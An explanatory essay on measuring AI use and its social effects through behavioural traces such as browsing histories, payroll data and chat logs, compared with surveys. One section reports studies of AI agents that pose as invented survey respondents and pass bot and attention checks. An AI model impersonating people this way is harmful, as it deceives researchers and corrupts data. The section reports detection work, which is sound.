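# Measuring AI's effects on social life from behavioural traces instead of surveys

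## What behavioural traces are and how they are judged

A researcher who wants to know how often someone uses an AI chatbot (a program, such as ChatGPT, that replies to typed messages in ordinary language) can ask the person, or get permission to read their browser history and count the visits to the chatbot's website. The person's answer is a self-report, which means what people say about their own behaviour or state in a survey, diary or interview. The browser history is a behavioural trace, a record that people leave by what they do and that exists for some purpose other than answering a researcher's question, in this case helping the person find old pages again.

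The two figures often disagree, and each has its own errors. People forget and round. Some do not know the answer because they may be using AI inside specialised software without realising it, as the economist Nathan Goldschlag points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The browser history misses whatever the person typed into the chatbot's phone app. It also tracks a device rather than a person, and people own several devices and share some of them, a problem that Araujo and Neijens (2021) describe for digital data generally in *Unobtrusive Measures for Media Research*.

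Researchers now use traces to study AI's effects on four parts of social life: work, writing and speech, attention online, and personal relationships. Payroll firms record whom each employer pays and how much. Journals and websites keep published text, and podcasts keep recorded speech. Browsers log which sites people visit, and chatbot companies store conversations in which people ask for code, advice or companionship.

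Behavioural traces are less clearly separate from self-report than the definitions suggest. People who post on social media are not taking part in a study, but they shape their posts for an audience. Volunteers who let researchers install tracking software know they are being tracked, though they are not answering questions when they browse.

Economists use the word "microdata" for any file with one row per person or firm, so a file of survey answers can be mistaken for a trace. The US Current Population Survey, the source of much American research on AI and jobs, is a monthly survey of more than 65,000 households, and every row records what a person told an interviewer. Goldschlag notes that it has no questions about AI. Researchers take each respondent's stated occupation and attach an exposure score, an estimate of how much of that occupation's work AI could do or already does. Findings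 from this method may be sound, but they don't show whether any particular respondent has ever used a chatbot. Administrative records, which payroll firms, tax offices and registries keep for their own business, produce tables that look the same, but their data come from transactions.

### Worn tiles and empty bottles

The idea is much older than AI. In 1966 four American social scientists, Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell, Richard Schwartz and Lee Sechrest, published *Unobtrusive Measures*, which scholars usually treat as the first systematic account of the approach. According to a history quoted in *Unobtrusive method* (Harvey, 2012), the book grew out of an informal seminar at Northwestern University where thinking up new methods became a game. In one of the book's examples, the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry wore out every six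 weeks, while tiles elsewhere in the building lasted for years, so the rate of replacement measured how popular the chicks were. In another, an investigator estimated how much whisky people drank in an officially "dry" town by counting the empty bottles in their rubbish bins.

Tiles and bottles are physical traces. The book gives two chapters to archives, such as sales figures and voting records, and one to simple observation, such as noting how much Black and white students sat apart in the lecture halls of two colleges. Nearly all the evidence on AI comes from archives in this sense. Webb and his co-authors saw two lasting weaknesses in archives, which Araujo and Neijens summarise. Selective deposit means only some behaviour enters the record, and selective survival means only some of the record lasts. A chatbot company's logs have both weaknesses, since they hold nothing from people who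 use a rival product and lose any conversations that users delete.

Webb and colleagues argued that interviews and questionnaires intrude on the setting they are meant to describe, can create attitudes as well as measure them, and reach only people who are accessible and willing. But their main objection was that social scientists used interviews alone. "No research method is without bias," they wrote. They wanted researchers to keep the interview but also test the same claim with other measures whose weaknesses differ, and to put more weight on the measures with the least irrelevant variation.

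Agreement between two measures adds little if they share a fault. For example, the logs of two chatbot companies may show that people use AI for similar things, but both leave out everyone who uses neither product. Webb and colleagues also warned that attempts to confirm a result by several methods often produce inconsistent findings, which are awkward to write up and difficult to publish. Such findings are common in research on AI.

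Half a century later the sociologist Matthew Salganik updated the argument for digital records in *Bit by Bit* (2017). Companies and governments create these records to provide services, make profits or administer laws, and researchers then repurpose them. The data were designed, even though they look "found", so Salganik advises researchers to learn as much as they can about who designed them and why. He also suggests that researchers imagine the ideal dataset for their question and compare it with the one they have.

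Salganik lists ten common characteristics of found data, three of them usually helpful. The data are large, which lets researchers look at small groups. They are always on. Nobody had planned a survey around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but payroll systems were already running, so economists can study the months before it. They are also non-reactive. People may change their behaviour when they know that someone is measuring or judging it, but most do not know about the recording or have stopped noticing it. They may still perform for one another, however. Salganik quotes an interviewee who had problems like everyone else and was "just not putting them on Facebook".

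Three of the seven troublesome characteristics matter most for AI. Found data are incomplete. They commonly lack people's age, sex or education, what the same people do on other platforms, and any direct measure of the abstract concept the researcher is studying. They are also unrepresentative of the wider population. Finally, they drift, meaning that what a measure picks up changes over time although its definition stays the same. Salganik distinguishes drift in who uses a system, in how they use it, and in the system itself. During the 2013 Gezi protests in Turkey, people stopped using the protest's hashtags once everybody knew the subject, so counting hashtags would have made the discussion seem to fade while the protests grew. Chat logs can drift in all three ways at once, because new kinds of people keep joining, existing users find new purposes, and the company keeps replacing the model.

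### Who uses AI, what for, and what changed

A trace may answer any of three questions, and much confusion comes from using the answer to one as if it settled another.

An adoption rate is the share of a group that uses AI. For American businesses in 2025, Goldschlag found estimates ranging from 9 to 78 percent. Differing definitions explain much of that range. The highest estimate comes from a survey of executives that counted robots and autonomous vehicles among AI-related technologies. When the US Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function, the share of firms answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, instead uses a behavioural trace, its customers' payments for AI products. The share of customers paying for them reached 48 percent in February 2026. This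 measure doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but Ramp's customers don't represent American businesses as a whole. Payments also miss employees who use free tools on their own initiative, which Kertai (2026), in *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data*, thinks could make company-level data understate adoption significantly.

Collecting more data does not make an unrepresentative sample representative. Salganik's example is a study of the 2009 German election in which each party's share of more than 100,000 tweets matched its share of the vote. The study had left out the Pirate Party, which got more mentions than any other party, and the tweets predicted the result very poorly when it was included.

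Analysts usually use chat logs to study what people use AI for. They report a task's chat share, which is the share of all chats on a platform that they assign to that task. This can differ from the task's adoption rate, the share of users who use AI for it, because some people chat more than others. If one programmer has ten chats a day about code and nine teachers each have one about lesson plans, code makes up more than half of the chats, though only a tenth of the users are programmers.

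The remaining question is what changed because of AI. Most people want this answered, but counts of use can't answer it. Kertai observes that two companies in the same industry can report similar employment while one has built AI into its daily operations and the other is running a small pilot in a single department. An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate this counterfactual.

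The usual way to build one is to find a similar group that AI has touched less and compare the changes in the two. Take some invented payroll figures for young workers:

| | Before chatbots | After chatbots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 2,000 | 1,800 | −10% |
| Electricians | 500 | 480 | −4% |

AI may not explain all 200 lost developer jobs, because electricians, whose work chatbots barely affect, also lost jobs, perhaps as the whole economy slowed. If developer jobs had fallen by 4 percent, as electrician jobs did, 1,920 would have remained. This number is the counterfactual. The estimated effect of AI is then 1,800 − 1,920 = −120 jobs, a loss of 6 percent of the original 2,000. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from another. The subtraction uses percentages because the groups differ in size. Subtracting raw job losses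 (200 − 20 = 180) would assume that a downturn eliminates the same number of jobs in a large occupation as in a small one.

The comparison assumes that the two groups would have moved together without AI. Later records can't confirm this, but earlier ones can make it more or less believable. Suppose that in the year before chatbots arrived, developers had already shrunk by 5 percent and electricians by 1 percent. AI could not have caused that 4-point gap, which leaves only about 2 of the 6 points to explain. The comparison also fails if something else hit only one group at the same moment. Goldschlag suggests working from home as a candidate, which is most common in many of the same occupations that score high for AI exposure. The comparison fails too if AI also reached the electricians, for example through the office staff who book their jobs, and the method would then understate the damage.

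*Unobtrusive Measures* describes an early study with a similar design. Researchers used library withdrawals to study television's effect on a community, and found that fiction loans dropped while nonfiction loans did not. Nonfiction loans serve as the comparison group, as the electricians do, because a cause such as shorter library hours should have reduced both kinds of loan. The comparison cannot exclude a cause that affected only fiction, such as a run of dull novels. The book's general advice is to list such plausible rival explanations and try to rule each one out. It also advises using randomised experiments wherever possible, because chance then decides who gets the treatment, which removes most rival explanations. An employer can give an AI tool to a random half of its staff, but nobody can do the same with a language or a national labour market, so records are usually the only evidence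 for those questions.

Questions about cause are the hardest to answer, but they depend least on having a representative sample. Salganik illustrates this with John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1853–54. Snow compared similar households that bought water from two companies, one of which had moved its intake upstream of the main sewage outlet. Customers of the other company were ten times more likely to die. The households did not represent London, so they could not be used to estimate how common cholera was there, but comparing them still gave good evidence about its cause. Likewise, one payroll firm's clients may be a poor guide to how many jobs a country has but a decent guide to whether two kinds of job have diverged. Whether the same divergence would appear among other employers depends on why it happened.

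### Validity, privacy cost and manipulability

Validity is how far a measure captures what it is said to measure. Salganik suggests testing it by restating a finding in terms of the data. In his hypothetical example, the claim that more intelligent people earn more money becomes the finding that Twitter users who wrote longer words were more likely to mention luxury brands. Even a trillion tweets would not fix that mismatch. Similarly, "AI is destroying entry-level work" may become "the number of workers aged 22 to 25 on one payroll firm's books fell faster in occupations with high exposure scores", which could be true even if the broader claim is false. A trace can also lose validity over time. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from search queries.

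How far a trace intrudes on privacy depends on what it lets other people learn about the person who left it, weighed against what that person agreed to. Counting words in published articles hardly intrudes at all. Chat logs can intrude a great deal, because people type in things they would tell few others. Removing names gives limited protection, since a detailed record may allow re-identification, which is working out whose it is from the remaining details. Privacy also conflicts with validity, because the obvious way to fill in an incomplete record is to link it with others. A chat log might gain an age, an occupation and a salary, and each link makes the combined file more revealing and more dangerous if it leaks. For economic statistics, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose a way to avoid this conflict in Brookings' *Counting AI*. AI companies already meter how much text their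 models process, and they could report totals by industry and region without personal identifiers. However, an outsider who sees only totals cannot check how the company sorted its customers, or connect use to what later happened to anyone.

Manipulability is how easily someone can alter the record without altering the behaviour it is supposed to reflect. Wearing out museum tiles on purpose would take real effort, but a script can inflate a website's visitor numbers, and Araujo and Neijens list bots that do this among the standard limits of digital data. Reactivity belongs here too, because people who leave a trace without thinking about it have no reason to fake it, but may gain one once a teacher, an editor or an employer starts to judge them by it. The company that holds the records also has interests. Goldschlag warns that businesses' incentives differ from a government's in ways that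 can threaten the reliability of their statistics, and that a firm may stop publishing them when doing so is no longer profitable.

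## How well people report their own AI use

Researchers can check what people say about their AI use when the same people also share a record of it. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley and colleagues (2025) did this. They collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public, about 14 million site visits in all. Well-known AI sites accounted for an average of 1 percent of the students' visits and 0.44 percent of the public's. Among the students, a small number of heavy users produced most of the AI traffic.

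The researchers also asked members of the public how often they used AI. The correlation between their answers and their histories was only 0.329, which means that one measure accounts for about 11 percent of the variation between people in the other.

Part of the mismatch comes from the histories. They came from desktop Chrome, so people who truthfully report using ChatGPT's phone app appear to exaggerate. Visits are also a rough measure of use, since a person may spend an hour with a chatbot on one page and open thirty pages to buy a pair of shoes. If the errors in the answers are unrelated to the errors in the histories, the correlation between answers and histories equals the product of their correlations with true use. Suppose the histories correlate with true use at 0.7, an invented figure. The answers would then correlate with true use at 0.329 ÷ 0.7 = 0.47, which is higher but still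 poor.

Researchers had found much the same for older technology. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 66 comparisons of reported and logged use of digital media, mostly phones, covering about 52,000 people, and found an average correlation of 0.38. Individual studies varied widely around that average, so McKinley's figure is no evidence that people report AI use worse than phone use.

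A correlation shows whether the people who report more also do more, but not whether the amounts are right. In one study in the review, 45 people reported an average of 73 minutes of use where the log showed 4, yet the correlation was 0.87. Of 49 comparisons, only three had a reported average within 5 percent of the logged one, while 23 were too high and 23 too low, so researchers can't correct self-reports by scaling every answer down. Parry and colleagues found no clear evidence that people reported more accurately under any of the conditions they examined, such as when asked about time spent rather than number of uses.

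### Where the errors come from

Parry and colleagues explain that people find it hardest to recall things they do often and in the middle of other things, because the separate occasions are hard to tell apart. Much phone use consists of brief interactions of this kind, and so does much chatbot use, such as asking a quick question while writing an email.

People report their AI use more accurately when the question is narrow. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave some students a ChatGPT account and let them use AI on a learning task. This raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points according to the account logs and by 60.9 points according to the students. The students only had to remember whether they had used AI for one task. They were less accurate about what they had used it for, and under-reported drafting and editing text compared with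 the logs.

Use over a longer period seems harder to describe accurately. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) relies on data donation, in which people export their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. Before donating their chats, participants reported which role the AI most often played for them, and only 12 of 52 were right. They tended to miss times they had consulted it like an oracle on personal questions. "Decision-Maker" was the most common role in the chats but third in the reports, while "Deliberator" was second in the reports but second to last in the chats. Perhaps people remember a long discussion better than a quick request for an answer, or prefer to think of themselves as deliberating. Software sorted the chats into roles, so classification errors may explain some of the mismatch.

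*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a small master's thesis from Delft, found a similar pattern: survey answers matched chat logs better on how much people used ChatGPT than on how they used it. The thesis compared survey answers from 24 donors with 24 donated chat logs, without linking any answer to any log. Reported and logged frequency roughly agreed, but people mostly described writing paragraphs, while the logs contained far more one-line messages.

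Asking people what they would do, instead of what they did, avoids memory errors, but the answers can still be wrong. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people in total. In one, some participants did four short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, with a chatbot available, while others only said whether they would prefer to do such tasks alone or with AI. The second group said they would use AI for 33 percent of the tasks, but the first group used it for 47 percent. On the easier versions, the figures were 20 and 38 percent.

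Yu and colleagues used separate groups because stating a preference might have changed what people did next. Because of this design, the study cannot show whether any individual misjudged their own behaviour. The researchers also asked people what they preferred, not what they expected to do. Someone may prefer to add two numbers unaided and still type them into a chatbot that is already open.

The same researchers found that people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds. People's forecasts of how long the tasks would take without AI were about right. The tasks were short, and people were predicting the savings rather than recalling them, but the result is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

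Some people use AI without knowing it. Goldschlag noted this of specialised software, and it now happens in ordinary web searches. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that about six in ten visited a search page with an AI-generated summary that month. Someone who encountered AI only in this way might well say that they don't use it.

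Whether someone reports their AI use correctly depends on what the question means by "use". The US Census Bureau's adoption rate for firms rose by seven points when it asked about AI in any business function, though firms' actual use had hardly changed. Vague scales also make answers hard to compare. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asked people to rate their use from 0 ("I never use AI") to 10 ("I use AI all the time"). Two people who each have ten chats a week could choose 3 and 7, depending on whom they compare themselves with.

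Sometimes a survey question and a log measure different things. *How we browse* (Lut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that 81 percent of its 31 participants overestimated their daily hours online compared with the log. But the question covered all time online, while the log came from a Chrome extension that could not record phone use.

People also adjust their answers to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, suspected that this bias helps explain why estimates of AI use in the same setting differ by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. Accurate answers should have produced roughly matching figures, but the figure for peers was about 30 points higher. As the broadcaster KQED points out, students may be hiding their own use, overestimating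 everyone else's, or both. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Behavioural traces can help identify AI use that people don't report. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites work by Rismanchian and colleagues on written assignments in a philosophy course, where more than half of the students who showed clear patterns of AI use denied it. Those patterns don't prove AI use, so a few of the denials may have been honest.

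At work, people may instead overstate their AI use when employers want them to adopt it. Asked about this possibility in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed that the context matters. A comparison of students with office workers could therefore reflect what each group thinks it ought to say, and surveys of scientists about writing with AI face the same problem. Survey researchers have techniques for getting franker answers, but *The Social Desirability Atlas* warns that these can confuse people or make the question seem more sensitive.

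### What the errors do to a study

Many studies relate self-reported AI use to some outcome. For example, Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 US adults and found that greater AI use was associated with modestly more depressive symptoms, according to HealthDay's *Greater Generative AI Use Tied to More Depressive Symptoms* (2026). How misreporting affects such a finding depends on whether the errors are random.

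Suppose first that they are, so that people with many symptoms misreport their use in the same way as people with few. The errors then blur the relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation of reported use with true use

If the true correlation between AI use and an outcome is 0.30, and people's reports of their use correlate with their true use at 0.33, a study that relies on those reports will find a correlation of about 0.10. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual 5 percent threshold, a study needs about 85 people, but for 0.10 it needs about 800. A small study may therefore miss the relationship, while a study with 20,000 people will detect it but underestimate its strength.

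If the errors are random, researchers can correct for them by dividing the observed correlation by 0.33. But if people with more symptoms misreport differently, the correction makes the estimate worse. For example, if people with and without depressive symptoms both have ten chats a week, but the first group reports fourteen and the second reports eight, the survey would show a link between AI use and depression that does not exist, and dividing by 0.33 would triple it. If the group with symptoms underreported their use instead, a real link could vanish.

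Parry and colleagues could not determine which kind of error is more common, but they lean towards systematic error. Several of the studies they reviewed found that people's accuracy depended partly on how much they used the technology. One found that accuracy was directly related to well-being, which is the outcome in many studies of AI use. Nobody has yet shown whether the same holds for reports of chatbot use.

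### Survey answers written by AI

Everything so far assumes that a person answered the questions, but Westwood (2025) showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that a program could do it instead. His program used a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and he gave it an invented identity with an age, an income and a home state. It kept its answers consistent throughout the survey and passed nearly all the standard checks that survey firms use to catch bots and careless respondents.

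Showing that a program can do this does not show that such programs are answering real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that he treated several different problems as one: a person asking a chatbot for help with an answer, someone sending an AI agent (a program that acts on its own) to fill in one survey, and someone keeping agents enrolled in a survey company's panel for months with believable account histories. The last is much harder, and Westwood had not tested it. The journal that published his paper rejected this reply. One of its authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits paid survey participants, and another used to advise the company.

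Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They detected agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and in 1 percent or fewer everywhere else. Most of the suspect responses appeared to come from traditional scripts. Careless or dishonest humans were a much bigger problem. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because the company has not let them examine the tool.

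Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first ran their tests on 211 people in person, and 2.4 percent failed. They then ran the tests on seven online platforms. The failure rate was 6 percent on Prolific, 20 percent on a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics, and 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. People who paste in text from elsewhere can also fail, so not all of the failures are agents, which may partly explain why the rates are higher than Gordon's.

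The suspect answers changed the results on a question about whether it is acceptable to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests found it much more acceptable than those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, their answers raised the average rating well above that of the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the flagged answers. Surveys of AI use could be skewed in the same way, because people who use AI to answer them are more likely to be heavy users.

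People who get help from a chatbot are probably more common than AI agents. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove that they used a chatbot, but few other explanations come to mind for so many people doing it.

The low rates of agents on most platforms may not last. They are low partly because running an agent has taken money or technical effort, while surveys pay little. Rilla and colleagues tested nine agents on one survey in early 2026, and three ran on the researchers' own computer with electricity as the only cost. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check detected them all. Their free-text answers were the clearest sign that they were agents, so the researchers recommend keeping open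 questions in surveys and analysing the answers.

### What surveys can do that records cannot

Chat logs and payment records include only people who use AI. A survey with a good sample can also reach those who don't. The best method is a probability sample, in which researchers pick people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as a list of home addresses. This also reduces the threat of AI-written answers, because nobody can sign up thousands of fake people when researchers choose whom to invite.

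Researchers can also use surveys to ask people why they use AI. McKinley's browsing histories showed that someone had opened ChatGPT, but not whether they were writing an essay or were just curious. Even a full chat log rarely shows how a person felt afterwards, or why someone else stopped using AI. Self-reports may be the only direct evidence of these things.

Researchers can also check a survey's sample against official statistics. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measures AI use at work with the Real-Time Population Survey, which copies many of its questions word for word from the Current Population Survey to allow this comparison. It questions about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. They are not a probability sample, because Qualtrics recruits them from an online panel of volunteers. It fills quotas so that the sample resembles the country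 on characteristics such as age, sex, education and income.

The survey's sample can only be usefully checked against the country on characteristics that had no quotas, because the researchers chose the sample to match on the others. Before weighting, the share of workers in each broad occupation group correlated with the official share at 0.85. The correlation of 1.00 after weighting isn't further evidence, because the weights use the official occupation figures. The survey also comes close to government figures on hours worked, earnings, job tenure and working from home. Its estimate of how many people use ChatGPT is close to one from a survey that drew random addresses and included people without internet access.

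These checks make it more likely that the survey reached an ordinary mix of workers. They also offer some protection against invented respondents, because careless or random answers would be unlikely to reproduce the country's mix of jobs. That matters because a fifth of the people Zhang and colleagues recruited through a Qualtrics panel failed an AI test. The protection is incomplete, however, because Westwood's program also gave sensible answers, such as rents that rose with income. Bick and colleagues do filter out low-quality responses.

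None of this shows that respondents describe their AI use accurately, because the Current Population Survey doesn't ask about AI and there is nothing to compare their answers with. Bick and colleagues instead make the question easier to answer. They show each person the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then ask which ones they do and which of those they regularly use AI for. Recognising a task on a list takes less memory than estimating a number of chats.

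The method also gives an adoption rate for each task, which is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it. Chat logs cannot supply these rates, and Bick and colleagues find that the rates differ considerably from what the logs show about how AI is used. In most of the tasks and occupations they studied, fewer than half of the workers used AI. They argue that the reasons people doing nearly the same work make different choices about using AI may matter as much as which tasks AI can do, and chat logs contain no information about the workers who don't use it.

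Some panels now collect both survey answers and behavioural traces from the same people, including the panel run by the polling company Ipsos, which sold Pew Research Center its browsing data. Researchers can then ask people about their motives and check their behaviour, but some people drop out. Of the 1,254 people who answered Pew's pilot survey in November 2023, Pew had usable browsing data for 900 by March 2025. Some had left the panel and others would not share their records. Those who remained may be less concerned about privacy, or less busy, than those who dropped out.

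## Chat logs: how conversations become statistics on AI use

Bick and colleagues question about 5,000 people a quarter, while more than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Chat logs, the stored records of people's exchanges with a chatbot, hold detail that no survey could collect. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in the June edition of its Economic Index (2026) that requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and that people most often asked for sleep advice around 5 a.m. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

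Millions of conversations are too many to sort by hand, so language models sort them, and staff need not read the chats. The resulting percentages depend on several choices that rarely appear in headlines.

### From a conversation to a percentage

A company begins by drawing a sample of conversations. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used more than four million Claude conversations. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from the first nine months of 2024. Half were chosen at random, and the other half from conversations in which the user had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The largest sample is in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. These came from the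 Gemini chatbot, the chatbot-like search page called AI Mode, and the interface that programmers use to connect their own software to Gemini.

A language model then matches the conversations to O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into tasks. O\*NET has 18,796 tasks, many of them nearly identical, and groups them into 2,040 detailed activities, then into 332 broader ones, then 37, then 9. For example, the economist's task of compiling and analysing data to explain economic trends falls under "Analyze market or industry conditions", one of the 332. So does some of the work of credit analysts, political scientists and marketing managers. Researchers who compare platforms mostly use the 332 activities, and they usually call these tasks too.

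Counting the labels gives each task's share of chats. Handa and colleagues also calculated shares for occupations. Each of the 18,796 original tasks belongs to an occupation, so a chat that the model matches to a programmer's task counts towards programmers' share, even if a student typed it.

The companies do not agree on what to count. OpenAI labels each message separately, and the model sees the ten messages before it as context. Anthropic gives one label to a whole conversation. Microsoft also looks at whole conversations but allows several labels, or none, and divides the conversation equally among them. Suppose that somebody sends nine messages to fix a faulty program and learn why it failed, then opens a new chat and sends one message asking for a translation. The three methods would give roughly these results:

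| Method | Programming | Learning | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count messages (OpenAI) | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Count conversations (Anthropic) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Split conversations (Microsoft) | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The person did the same things in every row, and none of the methods is wrong. But a reader who sees that programming makes up 90 percent of use on one platform and 25 percent on another could easily conclude that the two platforms have different kinds of users.

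Microsoft's researchers also label every conversation twice, once for what the user is trying to do and once for what the AI does. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI's action is to train someone to use equipment. A study that labels only one side has to choose whether to count that chat as evidence about office workers or about trainers. The two sets of labels did not overlap in 40 percent of conversations.

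Tomlinson and colleagues checked their model's labels against those of three people who had not seen the model's answers. Iscenko and colleagues also used human raters, and had a model write artificial conversations about known tasks to see how often their software identified the right one. They judged the software at least as good as human experts, though less certain for narrow occupations than for broad groups. The human ratings in both studies are a limited check because the raters see only the conversation, as the model does. If the text never mentions that the user is a lawyer, the raters and the model will probably both miss it, and their agreement will make the label seem accurate when it isn't.

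### What the companies have found

People use chatbots most for writing, information and advice, and on some platforms for code. Handa and colleagues found that software development and writing made up nearly half of Claude use. Tomlinson and colleagues found that Copilot users mostly wanted to gather information, write and communicate. According to a summary in *What ChatGPT Users Want*, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 2025) found that 28.3 percent of requests were for practical guidance, 28.1 percent for writing and 21.3 percent for information. Most of the writing requests for work were to edit, translate or otherwise change text people already had.

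OpenAI's study also divided messages into work and non-work. The two were about equal in June 2024, but by July 2025 about 73 percent of messages were non-work. The number of work messages more than tripled during that year, but their share fell because non-work messages grew about eightfold.

The company now updates these figures regularly under the name OpenAI Signals. The current data cover messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent of requests. Writing fell to 21.4 percent, behind advice. It is unclear whether work has recovered some of its share since July 2025, when it was 27 percent, or OpenAI's methods have changed.

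A falling share of work messages could also mean that workers moved to accounts that OpenAI leaves out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that people generally manage themselves. It excludes accounts that organisations buy, as well as Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business and technical uses. When an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, their work messages drop out of the series, while any personal messages they send from home remain.

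The same problem affects the breakdown of work. In October 2026 OpenAI released shares for 165 of O\*NET's activities in nearly 100 countries, announcing them in *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026). Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026) reports that making decisions had the largest share of work requests in the US data, at 21.6 percent. Giving advice rose from 5.5 to 9.0 percent in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7 percent. Some programmers may have switched to Codex, so the fall probably doesn't mean they lost interest in AI.

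Other companies give different figures for work. Google's researchers put work at only 14 percent of use, excluding use through the API. Anthropic, which sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use, found that personal use made up around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. Much of the difference must come from the products, because Google's sample includes searches and Claude attracts programmers. But the labels are also uncertain, because a model has to infer the purpose of each conversation and some requests look the same at home and in the office. Anthropic classed 42 percent of conversations that produced translations as work and 44 percent as personal.

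ATLAS offers the most detail about life outside work because Google's researchers matched its chats to the categories of the American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spend a day. They found some AI use in activities that fill 98 percent of Americans' waking time. People generally chat most about the activities they spend the most time on, but government services and civic duties made up almost twenty times as large a share of the chats as of people's time. Nearly half of the chats about medical, legal, financial and government matters took place outside office hours.

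### Broad but shallow

Google's researchers found Gemini use in 68 percent of occupations, which together employ 88 percent of American workers. In the median occupation with any Gemini use, people used it for only 21 percent of tasks. In *Google: AI adoption at work is broad, but automation remains limited*, the news site Axios (2026) reported this as the average worker using AI for 21 percent of tasks.

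That is a different claim, which the data cannot support because they do not track individual workers. A task counted as covered if at least 25 people, anywhere in the world, appeared to have done it with Gemini during the two weeks. So all of an occupation's tasks could be covered even if almost none of its members used AI. The figure also depends on sample size. If Google had analysed twice as many interactions, more tasks would have reached 25 users and AI use would have looked deeper, without any change in behaviour.

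Tomlinson and colleagues had warned about such figures a year earlier. When they varied the cut-off for counting an activity as covered from 0.001 percent of chats to 1 percent, the share of workers with much of their work covered changed greatly. They concluded that usage data can be used to rank occupations but not to measure how much of the workforce AI affects in absolute terms. The same caution applies to Handa and colleagues' finding that 36 percent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. Google's equivalent figure is around 30 percent, and its researchers point out that their privacy rules are stricter.

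Estimates of automation differ too. Handa and colleagues classed 43 percent of Claude use as automation, in which people have the AI fulfil a request with little involvement of their own, and 57 percent as augmentation, in which they learn from the AI or work on something with it. Google's researchers found that attempts to automate a task from end to end made up less than 10 percent of chats about non-routine mental work, such as design or testing hypotheses. Claude's users may delegate far more, but the two studies also define automation very differently. Anthropic counts a chat as automation when someone asks for edits to an email and then asks for a more casual version. Google could well put the same chat in its separate category for reviewing and refining.

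Neither company's figure shows whether AI replaces workers. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of a tool that makes software developers 50 percent more productive. Employers might hire fewer developers, because fewer can do the same work, or more developers, because each one is worth more.

### What a chat share is made of

Bick and colleagues worked out what chat shares can reveal about adoption. Imagine that a country's workers do *N* pieces of work a week and that a share *ω* of these belong to one task, such as translating letters. That makes *Nω* pieces of translation. If a share *a* of the people who translate letters use AI for it, and they use it every time, AI helps with *Nωa* of them. If each of those takes *n* chats, the platform records *Nωan* chats about translation. Dividing by the number of chats about all tasks gives the chat share, and *N* cancels because it appears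 in both numbers:

chat share = (share of work × adoption rate × chats per use) ÷ total chats

A task's share of chats depends on how common the task is, what fraction of the workers who do it use AI for it, and how much chatting it takes. The share is the product of these three quantities divided by the sum of the same product over every task. A large share could therefore come from any of the three, and doesn't by itself show that many workers use AI for the task.

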